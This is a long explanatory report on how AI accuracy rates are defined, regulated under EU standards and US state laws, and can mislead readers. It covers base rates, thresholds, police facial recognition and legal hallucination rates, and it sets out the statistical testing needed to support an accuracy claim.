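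Accuracy and robustness now have separate documents, Part 4 and Part 5. DIN opened projects for both on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft of Part 4. According to a summary on StandICT.eu, an EU-funded site about technology standards, Part 4 will provide terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy and will not be specific to any sector. It is unlikely to set an accuracy rate for CV screening, because it also has to cover uses such as exam scoring and medical scanners.

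Narrower standards are also in development. Portail Qualité lists one for evaluating computer vision systems and an international one, ISO/IEC 23282, for evaluating systems that process language. ISO/IEC 23282 could help a company decide how to test software that reads CVs. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not find out whether anyone was developing them.

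#### Why the standards are unlikely to set a figure

Standards for lifts and machinery contain many numerical requirements, but those for AI do not. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to specify how companies should select, measure and document their metrics, but to let companies decide what level is acceptable. One reason is that uses vary. A 95% accuracy requirement might be far too strict for predicting who will do well in a job and far too lax for reading a date of birth from a CV, and the same tool does both. Another reason is that researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates in most fields, so a standards committee would have no scientific consensus to draw on.

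The committees are also reluctant to decide questions of value, such as how many good applicants a tool may reject to save recruiters a day's work. Engineers and company representatives have no special authority to answer such questions, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies usually avoid them. Frohnapfel and colleagues mention a related difficulty with fundamental rights. Products either comply with a standard or do not, whereas a judge asks whether an interference with somebody's rights was proportionate in the circumstances.

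These are good reasons not to set one accuracy figure for all high-risk AI, but weaker reasons to set no figures anywhere. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds the same lack of metrics and thresholds in the related requirement of robustness, meaning stable performance when inputs or conditions change. It proposes a layered approach in which general standards would define shared terms and principles, and separate standards for each field would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A public collection of methods, which providers could add to, would keep the framework current.

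A recruitment standard of this kind could be useful even without a minimum rate. It could specify which applications to test on, whose judgement counts as the right answer, and which groups to report separately. Without such rules, two companies can both honestly report 92% after measuring quite different things, and an employer can't use the figures to compare their tools.

Lay people will find this hard to follow. Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to standards, so the public has no free access to documents that spell out a public law. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, has at least called on the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are drafted, in a news item of 27 November titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

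### New state laws in the United States

Several US states instead regulate frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. From January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks for managing serious risks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 has required published frameworks since January 2026 and allows 15 days for incident reports. A similar Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

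These laws are mainly about preventing disasters, and a developer could comply with all of them without publishing an error rate. The CV company would be far too small to be covered, but the supplier of its language model might be. If so, an auditor in Illinois could examine that supplier every year without learning anything about how its model handles job applicants.

### What an applicant would get from each scheme

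ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves the most independent checking because it requires an outside auditor, but that auditor examines the organisation. The AI Act comes closest to the applicant's question because it requires evidence about the tool itself. However, the company may check that evidence on its own, and Kahdan and colleagues found that people give almost no weight to self-certification.

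| What lay people ask | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Assessment with the Fraunhofer catalogue | EU AI Act (recruitment tools, from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is it right? | Not on the certificate | In the assessment file | In the instructions for the employer, which should also be in a public database |
| Did it have to reach a minimum? | No | A target for this tool only | An "appropriate" level, which the company chooses |
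| Does it work for people like me? | Depends on the company's own procedures | Covered under fairness | Accuracy by group, in the file for authorities and sometimes in the instructions |
| Who checked? | An outside certifier | An assessor, or the developer | The company itself |
| Did an outsider run it on test cases? | Not as a rule | Possibly | Not required before sale |

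## How a correct percentage can mislead

Publishing an accuracy rate does little good if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Every kind of percentage described below could come from an honest test and correct arithmetic.

### Rare conditions

The hypothetical screening system in the first section tested 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, and was right 94.95% of the time. A program that called all the same people healthy would be right about the 9,900 healthy people and reach 99% accuracy, but it would miss every ill person.

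The useless program scores higher because accuracy counts every error the same. If one missed case is as bad as U false alarms, the useful system's 10 missed cases and 495 false alarms add up to 10U + 495, and the useless program's 100 missed cases add up to 100U. The useful system is then better if U is more than 5.5. For a serious illness, few doctors would hesitate to set U above that. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such factor rests on a contested assumption, that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service at all.

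Developers sometimes report "balanced accuracy" instead, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The useful system gets 92.5% and the useless one 50%. This ranks the two systems better, but it also has a built-in weighting. When 1% of people are ill, one missed case lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 false alarms.

Real systems can also be less accurate than simply telling every patient they are fine. The University of Essex (2026) reported in *New AI model can detect 99 per cent of skin cancer cases* that a model correctly identified 99.5% of skin cancers and 82.5% of harmless lesions in images from 19,295 people at private clinics. NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments, reports in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* that only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in England turn out to be skin cancer.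 If the model did equally well on 10,000 of those referrals, it would find 597 of the 600 cancers and wrongly flag 1,645 other people. Its accuracy would be 83.5%, compared with 94% for telling everyone they were fine.

### The app with "99.8% accuracy"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app claimed to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". They object that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as high without ever detecting it.

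Their reference leads to an Associated Press (2025) news item, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate*, which gives the figure for "ruling out cancer", not for detecting melanoma. The product is DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics. Medical Brief's *First AI skin cancer detector approved in Europe* repeats the 99.8% and gives 98.9% for dermatologists.

"Accuracy in ruling out cancer" most likely means the share of people given the all-clear who don't have cancer, which doctors call the negative predictive value. On that reading, the 99.8% is more impressive than the paper's example suggests. DERM assesses people already referred by a doctor, and 6% of urgent referrals have cancer, so giving everyone the all-clear would miss cancer in 60 of every 1,000 people. Among every 1,000 people given the all-clear by DERM, two would have cancer, compared with 11 among every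 1,000 cleared by dermatologists.

False alarms hardly affect the percentage of all-clears that are right, which is another weakness of the figure. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, which uses DERM, puts its effectiveness at detecting skin cancer at 97%. At that rate, if 600 of 10,000 people referred had cancer, the system would wrongly clear 18 of them. If it correctly cleared 90% of the 9,400 people without cancer, 99.8% of its all-clears would be right. If it cleared only half of them, 99.6% would still be right, but 4,700 people without cancer would need further checks instead of 940.

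### Base rates

A patient whom a system has just flagged wants to know how likely she is to be ill. Neither sensitivity nor specificity answers this. The answer is the share of alarms that are correct, which doctors call the positive predictive value and developers call precision:

share of alarms correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

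The table applies this to 10,000 people at three base rates. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in each case.

| Share of people who are ill | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct | Share of all-clears correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 97.4% |

A company could sell this system to a public screening programme, where 1% of people are ill, and to a specialist clinic, where 20% are. Both certificates could state the same two rates, but an alarm would probably be right at the clinic and wrong in the screening programme.

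A company can also raise the percentage without changing the software, by testing it on a group with a higher rate of illness. If the group has equal numbers of ill and healthy people, which is a convenient way to build a test set, 95% of alarms will be correct. That figure is true of the test set but far too high for the screening programme, where a smaller share of people are ill.

### Faces or alerts?

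UK police forces use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. Cameras scan passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide what to do.

The dispute is over what to divide the false alerts by. The official definition, in the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), divides them by everyone who passes the camera. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) divides them by the number of alerts. Its example is a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, where the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false. The error rate was 0.081% per face, or 87.5% per alert.

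POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. The force's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*, lists faces and alerts for each deployment. A few of its rows do not add up, so the January to August totals below are approximate. The last row comes from a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations, reported in Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

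| | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False, per face | False, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to August 2026 | 4.0 million | 2,370 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Cricklewood only, 3 August 2026 | 3,500 | 6 | 1 | 0.03% | 17% |
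| London stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The station trial's false-alert rate per face was as good as the Metropolitan Police's, but a camera that never raised an alert would have had a perfect rate. The Metropolitan Police had more than 2,000 correct alerts in each period, while the station trial had none. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

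The share of alerts that are false used to be the critics' best argument, but it now favours the police. Big Brother Watch counted 150 false alerts out of 175 between 2016 and May 2023, while in 2026 about one alert in 180 has been false. The group also complained that police sometimes recorded alerts as true without checking. The 2026 log lists unconfirmed true alerts separately, and there were about three dozen up to the end of August. Even if all of these were wrong, only about 2% of alerts would be false.

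Both rates are legitimate, but different people need them. Someone walking to the shops needs the rate per face, which is the chance that the camera will pick them out by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, as does anyone judging whether the officer was right to trust the alert.

The per-face rate is a weak safeguard on its own. The College of Policing suggests keeping it at 0.1% or less in most scenarios. With 4 million faces, that would allow 4,000 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police had about 2,360 true alerts over the same period, so it could have met the guideline even if most of its alerts were wrong.

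Neither rate covers the wanted people who walk past unnoticed, and the deployment log doesn't record them. Police can estimate how often the system misses someone only by putting known people, such as their own staff, on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

### Moving the cut-off

In the first section, changing the screening system's cut-off raised or lowered its accuracy by a few points. A maker willing to go further can get almost any headline percentage it wants. These results, invented for illustration, all come from the same software and the same 10,000 people.

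| Cut-off | Ill people found, of 100 | Healthy people flagged, of 9,900 | What the maker could truthfully advertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 3,960 | "Detects 99% of cases" |
| Medium | 90 | 495 | "95% accurate" |
| High | 40 | 10 | "99.3% accurate" |

At the high setting, the software is more accurate than the program that calls everybody healthy, and four out of five alarms are correct, but it misses 60 of the 100 ill people. A brochure might carelessly list "detects 99% of cases" and "99.3% accurate" side by side, although no single setting achieves both.

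Facial recognition has the same trade-off. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the National Physical Laboratory, which tested the Metropolitan Police's software, expected about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6 and found none in its tests at 0.64. At 0.56 and 0.58 it found more false alerts, and they fell disproportionately on Black people. The force's 2026 log lists a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment. That setting reduces false alerts but probably misses more wanted people. The College of Policing warns forces about the opposite risk, that they maximise detections until false alerts become unmanageable.

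Developers can avoid choosing a setting by reporting the area under the curve, which summarizes performance across all settings. But a hospital runs the software at one setting, and its patients are affected by the errors made at that setting. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that this measure can also be misleading when one outcome is extremely rare.

### What an average hides

Suppose that 95 of the 100 ill people in the screening example are over 40 and five are younger. The system finds 89 of the older people and one of the younger. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it is 94% for older people and 20% for younger ones. A 30-year-old who reads "finds 90% of cases" would greatly overestimate the system's chance of detecting the illness in someone their age.

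Publishing a rate for each group would fix this, but rates for small groups are unreliable. One more detection among the five younger patients would have doubled their figure to 40%. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics are smaller still. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of Black patients and still represent Black women poorly.

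The police figures show how hard small numbers are to interpret. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black. Ten cases is very few, but the result deserves investigation because, even if half of all the people scanned had been Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. A proper comparison would need the number of Black people who passed the cameras, but the deployment log does not break faces down by ethnicity.

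Results from other tests conflict, partly because the tests cover different software and settings. POST cites a 2023 analysis by the National Physical Laboratory that found no difference in performance between population groups. It also cites 2025 tests of one system used by UK police, in which Black women had the highest rate of false positive identifications, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8. A claim that a system treats groups equally is therefore incomplete unless it gives the software version and the threshold.

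DERM's 99.8% figure does not show a buyer that the system's performance is less certain for patients with black or brown skin, in whom skin cancer is less common. NICE requires a health professional to review these patients' results while the health service gathers more evidence.

Averages also mix serious errors with minor ones. Of the ten people wrongly matched in London, four were never stopped and officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. POST reports that retrospective facial recognition, which searches for a face from a photograph or recording after the event, was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Each of these wrong matches would count as one false positive. Likewise, the screening system's ten missed patients might include three who needed treatment that week, or none.

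### When the system writes text

A chatbot's answer may contain 20 statements, of which 18 are true and relevant, one is false, and one is true but irrelevant. Anyone calculating an error rate first has to decide what to count.

In an invented example, reviewers check 100 summaries of patients' records written by a program. Each summary contains 20 statements. The reviewers find 30 false statements, spread over 15 summaries, so the error rate is 1.5% of statements or 15% of summaries. Five other summaries contain nothing false but leave out an allergy. If the reviewers count omissions, the share of summaries with errors rises to 20%. If they count only errors that could harm a patient, it might fall to 8%.

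LexisNexis advertised its AI legal research tool, Lexis+ AI, as giving "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, in effect a hallucination rate of zero. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) tested several such tools on more than 200 legal questions and found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated more than 17% of the time. The paper counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. The two figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because LexisNexis's claim was about the linked citations, and a link can lead to a real court case that does not support the sentence next to it. But a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" would probably expect the answers to be right.

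Hallucination rates are also hard to compare when tools refuse questions. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI. But Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60%. A company could reduce its tool's hallucination rate to zero by making the tool refuse every question. The tests date from 2024 and today's products may do much better, but anyone publishing a new rate would still have to choose a definition.

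### The fewest figures that would help

Four counts cover most of these problems for a screening system: ill people found, ill people missed, healthy people flagged and healthy people cleared. A reader can calculate every rate in this section's first table from them, and can see at once if the maker tested on an unrealistic number of ill people. They must all come from the setting at which the product runs. The group results and the severe errors need a line each. For the system in the example, the label might read:

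- Tested on 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, at the setting used in the product.
- Found 90 of the 100 ill people.
- Wrongly flagged 495 of the 9,900 healthy people.
- Of the 585 people flagged, 90 were ill.
- Found 1 of 5 ill people under 40.
- Of the 10 people missed, 3 needed urgent treatment.

The fourth line can be calculated from the two above it, but few patients will add 90 to 495 and do the division. A clinic where the illness is more common would have to recalculate that line.

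For live facial recognition, the equivalent is the numbers of faces scanned, true alerts and false alerts, plus the result of a test with known people on the watchlist. A tool that writes text needs the share of answers with at least one error, the share it refused or left incomplete, and a one-sentence definition of an error.

This label has 55 words and 13 numbers, compared with two words and one number for "95% accurate". It would fit on a certificate or a hospital leaflet, but it is too long for an advertisement or a logo. Group results are the hardest part to keep short. Two sexes, three skin tones and four age bands make 24 groups, and giving a sensitivity and a specificity for each would add 48 numbers. A maker could put the full table online and print only the worst result, but somebody would have to set a minimum group size, because otherwise the worst result would often be a fluke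 in a group of five.

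## How a stated rate is tested

A label can give all the right counts and still be worthless if the company chose easy cases or marked the system's mistakes as correct. A sound test needs new cases with reliable answers to check the system against, and more of them than most people would expect.

To see how an accuracy claim could be checked, suppose a small company sells software that reads handwritten prescriptions for pharmacies and advertises it as "at least 99% correct". The company counts a reading as correct if the drug, the strength and the dose all match what the doctor wrote.

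### The three steps

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, propose a three-step procedure. They start from the fact that nobody can predict a large learned model's behavior from its design. The model may read four prescriptions correctly and fail on a fifth that looks much the same. The only way to learn its error rate is to test the model on random cases, much as researchers test whether a drug works.

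First, the company defines the product's application domain, the full range of cases it is for, precisely enough for someone to draw random cases from it. For example, "every handwritten prescription handed in at an Austrian pharmacy this year, scanned in colour at a set resolution" would do, because a tester could pick at random from a list of them, whereas "handwritten prescriptions" is too vague. For a medical product, Nessler and colleagues would include details such as the X-ray machine's specification, the instructions for positioning patients, and patients' ethnicity. They accept that the definition has to be in words, but independent experts in the field should all understand it the same way.

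In the second step, the company uses the risks to decide how often it can tolerate each kind of mistake. Misreading a brand name may only cause a delay, while misplacing a decimal point in a dose could kill someone. The tolerable rates become the minimum requirements, and the company should set them before it sees any results.

In the third step, a tester draws fresh cases from the domain and runs the finished model on them. Information about these cases must not have reached the training process, whether through similar training data or through what the engineers know. Nessler and colleagues call any breach of this rule cheating.

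How the tester draws cases can change the result a good deal. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, imagine software that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, the software could score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester instead draws equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% requires at least 60% on the red parts. A buyer therefore can't interpret an 80% score without knowing how the tester drew the parts.

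### The case against fixed test sets

AI researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed and often public sets of test items. Nessler and colleagues consider it a fallacy to certify products this way. Benchmarks are useful for comparing methods in research, where little depends on one model's score. But once a pass is worth money, nobody can rule out that information about the items will get into the training of the next product. They raise the same objection to a test set carefully built to be "representative". In their view, that word means nothing unless the tester drew the cases at random from a well-defined domain after the model was trained.

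Every test needs new cases and new reference answers, which makes the standard demanding. Using new cases also makes products slightly harder to compare, because one company may by chance get an easier sample than another.

Nessler and colleagues, writing while the EU AI Act was still a draft, complained that it demanded a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality. They said that assessing products on that basis would create a "false illusion of trust", which they called naive at best and grossly negligent at worst. They also thought it futile to regulate training data in the hope of making models fair, because only a test of the finished model can show whether it is fair.

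The complaint still partly applies to the adopted Act. The Act makes providers of high-risk systems test against thresholds, which resembles the second step, but the providers choose the thresholds and usually check their own compliance. The Act also requires test data to be representative, but Schweighofer and colleagues found in 2025 that this term still had no exact definition for large machine-learning datasets.

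The critics also had an interest in the outcome. Doms worked for the certifier TÜV Austria, and the research institutions where Nessler and Hochreiter worked had helped develop its AI audit catalogue. In July 2023, TÜV Austria and Nessler's employer opened a joint AI testing business called TRUSTIFAI, with Doms as managing director, according to Land Oberösterreich's *Österreichs erstes KI-Zertifizierungszentrum startet in OÖ* (2023), a regional government press document. Compulsory statistical testing would bring customers to such a business. This interest is a reason to be wary of the claim that lighter schemes are negligent, though it doesn't affect the statistics.

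### What TÜV Austria has put into practice

TÜV Austria now offers a certificate based on the three steps. It has completed projects in healthcare, industry and the automotive sector, and its catalogue has about 300 criteria, according to TÜV Austria's *Austria’s first AI testing and qualification hub*.

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes that auditors have found. Some companies had too few test cases to support their conclusions, and some skipped statistical testing or did it incorrectly. One example is a system trained and tested only on data from German-speaking countries but intended for all of Europe. Another is a developer who imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures. Auditors who read only a company's procedures could easily miss such problems.

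Schweighofer and colleagues state that the scheme is not accredited and that its certificate is not the assessment by a notified body that the AI Act requires for some products. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the full catalogue is not public, so outside auditors cannot use it directly, even though the method is supposed to let third parties repeat the test.

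### How many cases does "at least 99%" take?

Suppose the prescription software's true rate is exactly 99%. The chance that it reads n random prescriptions in a row without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be 5% or less, so that a system no better than 99% will rarely pass by luck:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The software therefore has to read 299 prescriptions without an error before the tester can state with 95% confidence that its true accuracy rate is above 99%. "95% confidence" means that a system with a true rate of 99% or lower would pass this test at most one time in 20, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

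For a claim of "at least 99.9%", the number of test cases needed rises to 2,995. The number is roughly three divided by the allowed error rate, so each extra nine in the claim makes the test about ten times as long.

A larger test can allow a few errors. With 1,000 prescriptions, software that is right exactly 99% of the time would make ten errors on average. It would make five or fewer about 6.6% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, and four or fewer about 2.9% of the time. The tester can therefore allow at most four errors, so the software has to score at least 99.6% to support a claim of 99%.

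A company that scores 990 out of 1,000 will probably want to advertise "99% correct". That is a fair best estimate, but the 95% interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%, so the result doesn't show that the software is right at least 99% of the time. Schweighofer and colleagues give a similar example with a minimum of 90%. A system that gets 94 out of 100 cases right fails, while one that gets 188 out of 200 right passes, although both score 94%.

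These rules protect buyers from bad products, but they also fail many good ones. The table shows how often two systems with a true accuracy above 99% would pass.

| Test cases | Errors allowed | Chance that a 99.5% system passes | Chance that a 99.9% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | nearly 100% |

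The 99.5% system makes only half the errors that the claim allows, and it still fails the 1,000-case test more than half the time.

### What this means for small firms

Suppose two companies each have software that is right 99.5% of the time, but the smaller company can afford only 299 test cases and the larger one can afford 3,000. The smaller company has a 78% chance of failing the test, and the larger one has an 8% chance. Buyers who look for the certificate will therefore tend to choose the larger company, even though its software is no better.

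Prescriptions are fairly quick to check. If a pharmacist needs two minutes for each, 3,000 take 100 hours. Medical screening is much harder to test. To show that a system finds at least 99% of ill people, a tester needs at least 299 ill people. If 1% of the population has the illness, a simple random sample would have to include about 29,900 people. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical parts of the domain if they adjust the calculation, so a tester could recruit ill people separately. Testing a separate 99% claim for each of 24 subgroups would take at least 7,176 ill people.

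A small firm can instead make a more modest claim. If it tests 299 prescriptions and finds no more than eight errors, it can state "at least 95% correct" with the same confidence. Its system, which is 99.5% accurate, would almost certainly pass. The claim would be honest, but it would look worse in a brochure than the large competitor's.

### Very rare errors

Suppose the company wants to show that its software gets the dose dangerously wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 prescriptions. The tester would need to check 29,956 prescriptions and find no such error. For a claim of fewer than one in a million, the tester would need to check about three million.

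Some industries demand far lower failure rates than that. Lohn (2020) reports in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that aviation standards allow low-risk systems about one failure every thousand hours, but the most critical systems only one every billion hours. Software that processes ten images per second would have to be 99.999997% accurate to meet even the low-risk standard. At the time, the best image classifiers misclassified more than one image in 100. Today's models are better, but the amount of testing required hasn't changed. To show that the software meets the low-risk standard, a tester would have to run it on about 108 million images in a row without an error. The strictest standard would require about three billion hours of operation without an error.

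Nobody can run such a test, so engineers also make the whole system safer than its parts. Lohn mentions backup components, limits on where a system may operate, and people who can step in. For prescriptions, the obvious safeguard is a pharmacist who checks every dose. A certificate could then describe that check as well as the software's error rate, which would require testing how often the pharmacist catches a mistake.

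### Leaked test items

The calculations so far assume that no information about the test cases was available in training. In practice, such information often leaks into training, and the score is then too high.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 case in which researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They put a random 80% of the images in the training set and the rest in the validation set, so many patients had images in both. The model could therefore rely partly on recognising patients instead of their illness. When the researchers later kept all of each patient's images in the same set, performance fell. The prescription company would make the same mistake if it trained and tested its software on the same doctors' handwriting but sold it to pharmacies that serve other doctors.

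Leaks can also come from details that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose recordings of one bird species come from a website that compresses its audio files, and recordings of another come from a website that doesn't. A model can learn to tell the files apart by their compression alone, and it will do very well on test recordings from the same two websites.

Leaks are harder to rule out with language models because they learn from much of what people publish online. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid leaks by asking specialists in theoretical physics for 50 problems whose answers were not publicly available. But some of the specialists had used AI tools while solving the problems, so the researchers could not rule out a leak.

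### Trying until it passes

Software whose true rate is exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If the company takes the test 14 times, with new prescriptions each time, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once. It can then advertise the pass without disclosing the failures.

The standard remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% among the planned attempts. If a company wants ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and its system has to read 528 prescriptions without an error to pass any one of them. The correction works only if the tester knows about every attempt.

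A company that repeats the test on the same cases can also adjust its product to them, even if it sees only the score. It keeps the changes that raise the score, some of which help only on those cases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face-recognition software, accepts only one submission from each developer every four months. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the limit is meant to slow developers' tuning to the test data and to save computing resources.

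### Cases that are not independent

Suppose the tester collects 1,000 prescriptions, ten from each of 100 doctors. If the software either can or can't read a given doctor's handwriting, it will get all ten of that doctor's prescriptions right or all ten wrong, so the test has only 100 independent cases. A perfect score would then support a claim of at least 97% accuracy, instead of 99.7%.

Usually the truth is somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate how alike the results within each group are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate:

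effective number of cases = number of cases ÷ [1 + (cases per group − 1) × likeness]

If the results for prescriptions from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.5, testing 1,000 prescriptions, ten from each of 100 doctors, measures accuracy about as precisely as testing 182 independent ones. A tester who can choose should take one prescription from each of 1,000 doctors.

Chatbots raise a similar problem because they can answer the same question differently each time. A tester who asks 100 questions ten times each gets 1,000 answers but has covered only 100 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which is how well a model would do on the larger population of similar questions that the test questions came from.

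Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. Repeating the same questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because another set of questions might have been harder. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, one model may be significantly better than another on a benchmark without being significantly better in general. A certificate should use the wider margin for generalized accuracy, since its readers will ask questions that were not in the test. Accuracy in the field may still differ from generalized accuracy, because real users may ask quite different kinds of questions.

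Keller and colleagues recommend considering a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how consistently each AI answers it. They tried it on results from 22 language models. A set of these models averaged about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging logical arguments. When the models answered the same question again, they were more likely to give a different result on the logic problems than on the table problems. A person who checks an answer by asking twice would therefore catch more mistakes on the logic task, a difference that the 83% alone does not show.

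NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also gives broader advice on running such tests. NIST invited public comments on it until March 2026.

### Updates after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. Nessler and colleagues designed their procedure mainly for "locked" systems, which do not change between assessments, although they think a few small, controlled updates might be acceptable before a new test. Schweighofer and colleagues think any change to the model invalidates the statistical guarantee.

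Retesting every update brings back the problem of repeated attempts. If a company tests 20 versions at 5% each, a poor one may well pass. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The simpler one is to test each version in turn at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. The other is to divide the 5% among the versions in advance, for example 2%, 2% and 1% for three versions. If a version fails, its share is lost, but if it passes, its share is added to the next version's, so the second version is tested at 4% if the first passes.

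Companies can also change a system's behaviour without changing the model. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe an illustrative case of a chatbot that answers questions using a collection of documents. When the company updates the collection, false answers rise from 4% to 9%, but nobody reassesses the chatbot because the model is the same. The case shows why a certificate should identify the whole system.

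*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) bases its proposal on the calibration certificates used for measuring instruments. A certified score would come with the method, the margin of error, the exact model and dataset, and a deadline for repeating the measurement. For the prescription software, that would mean "99.6% correct on 1,000 prescriptions, version 3.2, 95% interval 99.0% to 99.8%, retest by June".

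### When the reference answers are wrong

The tester compares the software's readings with what a pharmacist thinks the doctor wrote, and pharmacists misread handwriting too. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, perfect software will appear to make about ten errors in the 1,000-case test and will fail it 97% of the time. If only 0.5% are wrong, it will still fail more than half the time. To test a claim of 99% accuracy, the tester needs reference answers that are considerably more accurate than that.

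This has become a practical problem as AI systems have improved. In Chandra and colleagues' test, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 physics problems. After the final runs, the researchers found that two questions had not fully specified which conventions to use, so they accepted answers that were correct under any of the conventions the systems had chosen. With only 50 problems, each right answer marked wrong lowers the score by two percentage points, so two such mistakes could have reduced 98% to 94%.

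*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the problem on a much larger scale. Physicists reviewed answers to questions from six widely used benchmarks. On the three that drew on existing exercises and exams, they examined 152 answers that the original grading had marked wrong. Only four were real errors by the model, and the other 148 were marked wrong because of faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal to it.

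GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, but the reviewers had also dropped 86 of the 202 questions. For this and three other benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so they would have missed cases where a wrong reference answer matched the model's mistake. The corrected scores are probably much closer to the truth than the originals but may be somewhat too high.

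Testers can avoid this bias by rechecking some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. A second pharmacist could examine every prescription that the software and the first pharmacist read differently, plus a random sample of those they read the same way. The second pharmacist should not know which reading came from the software.

Government test sets contain mistakes too. In 2020, NIST adjusted some face-recognition results after removing images that should not have been in its test sets (NIST, 2021).

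### Who should run the test?

A company that tests its own product can do so cheaply and check each new version the same day. It also usually knows better than anyone where the product is likely to fail. But outsiders can't easily tell whether it looked at the test cases beforehand, how many times it tried, or how generously it marked the answers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want evaluators to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry and to test the whole system, which here would include the pharmacist who checks the readings.

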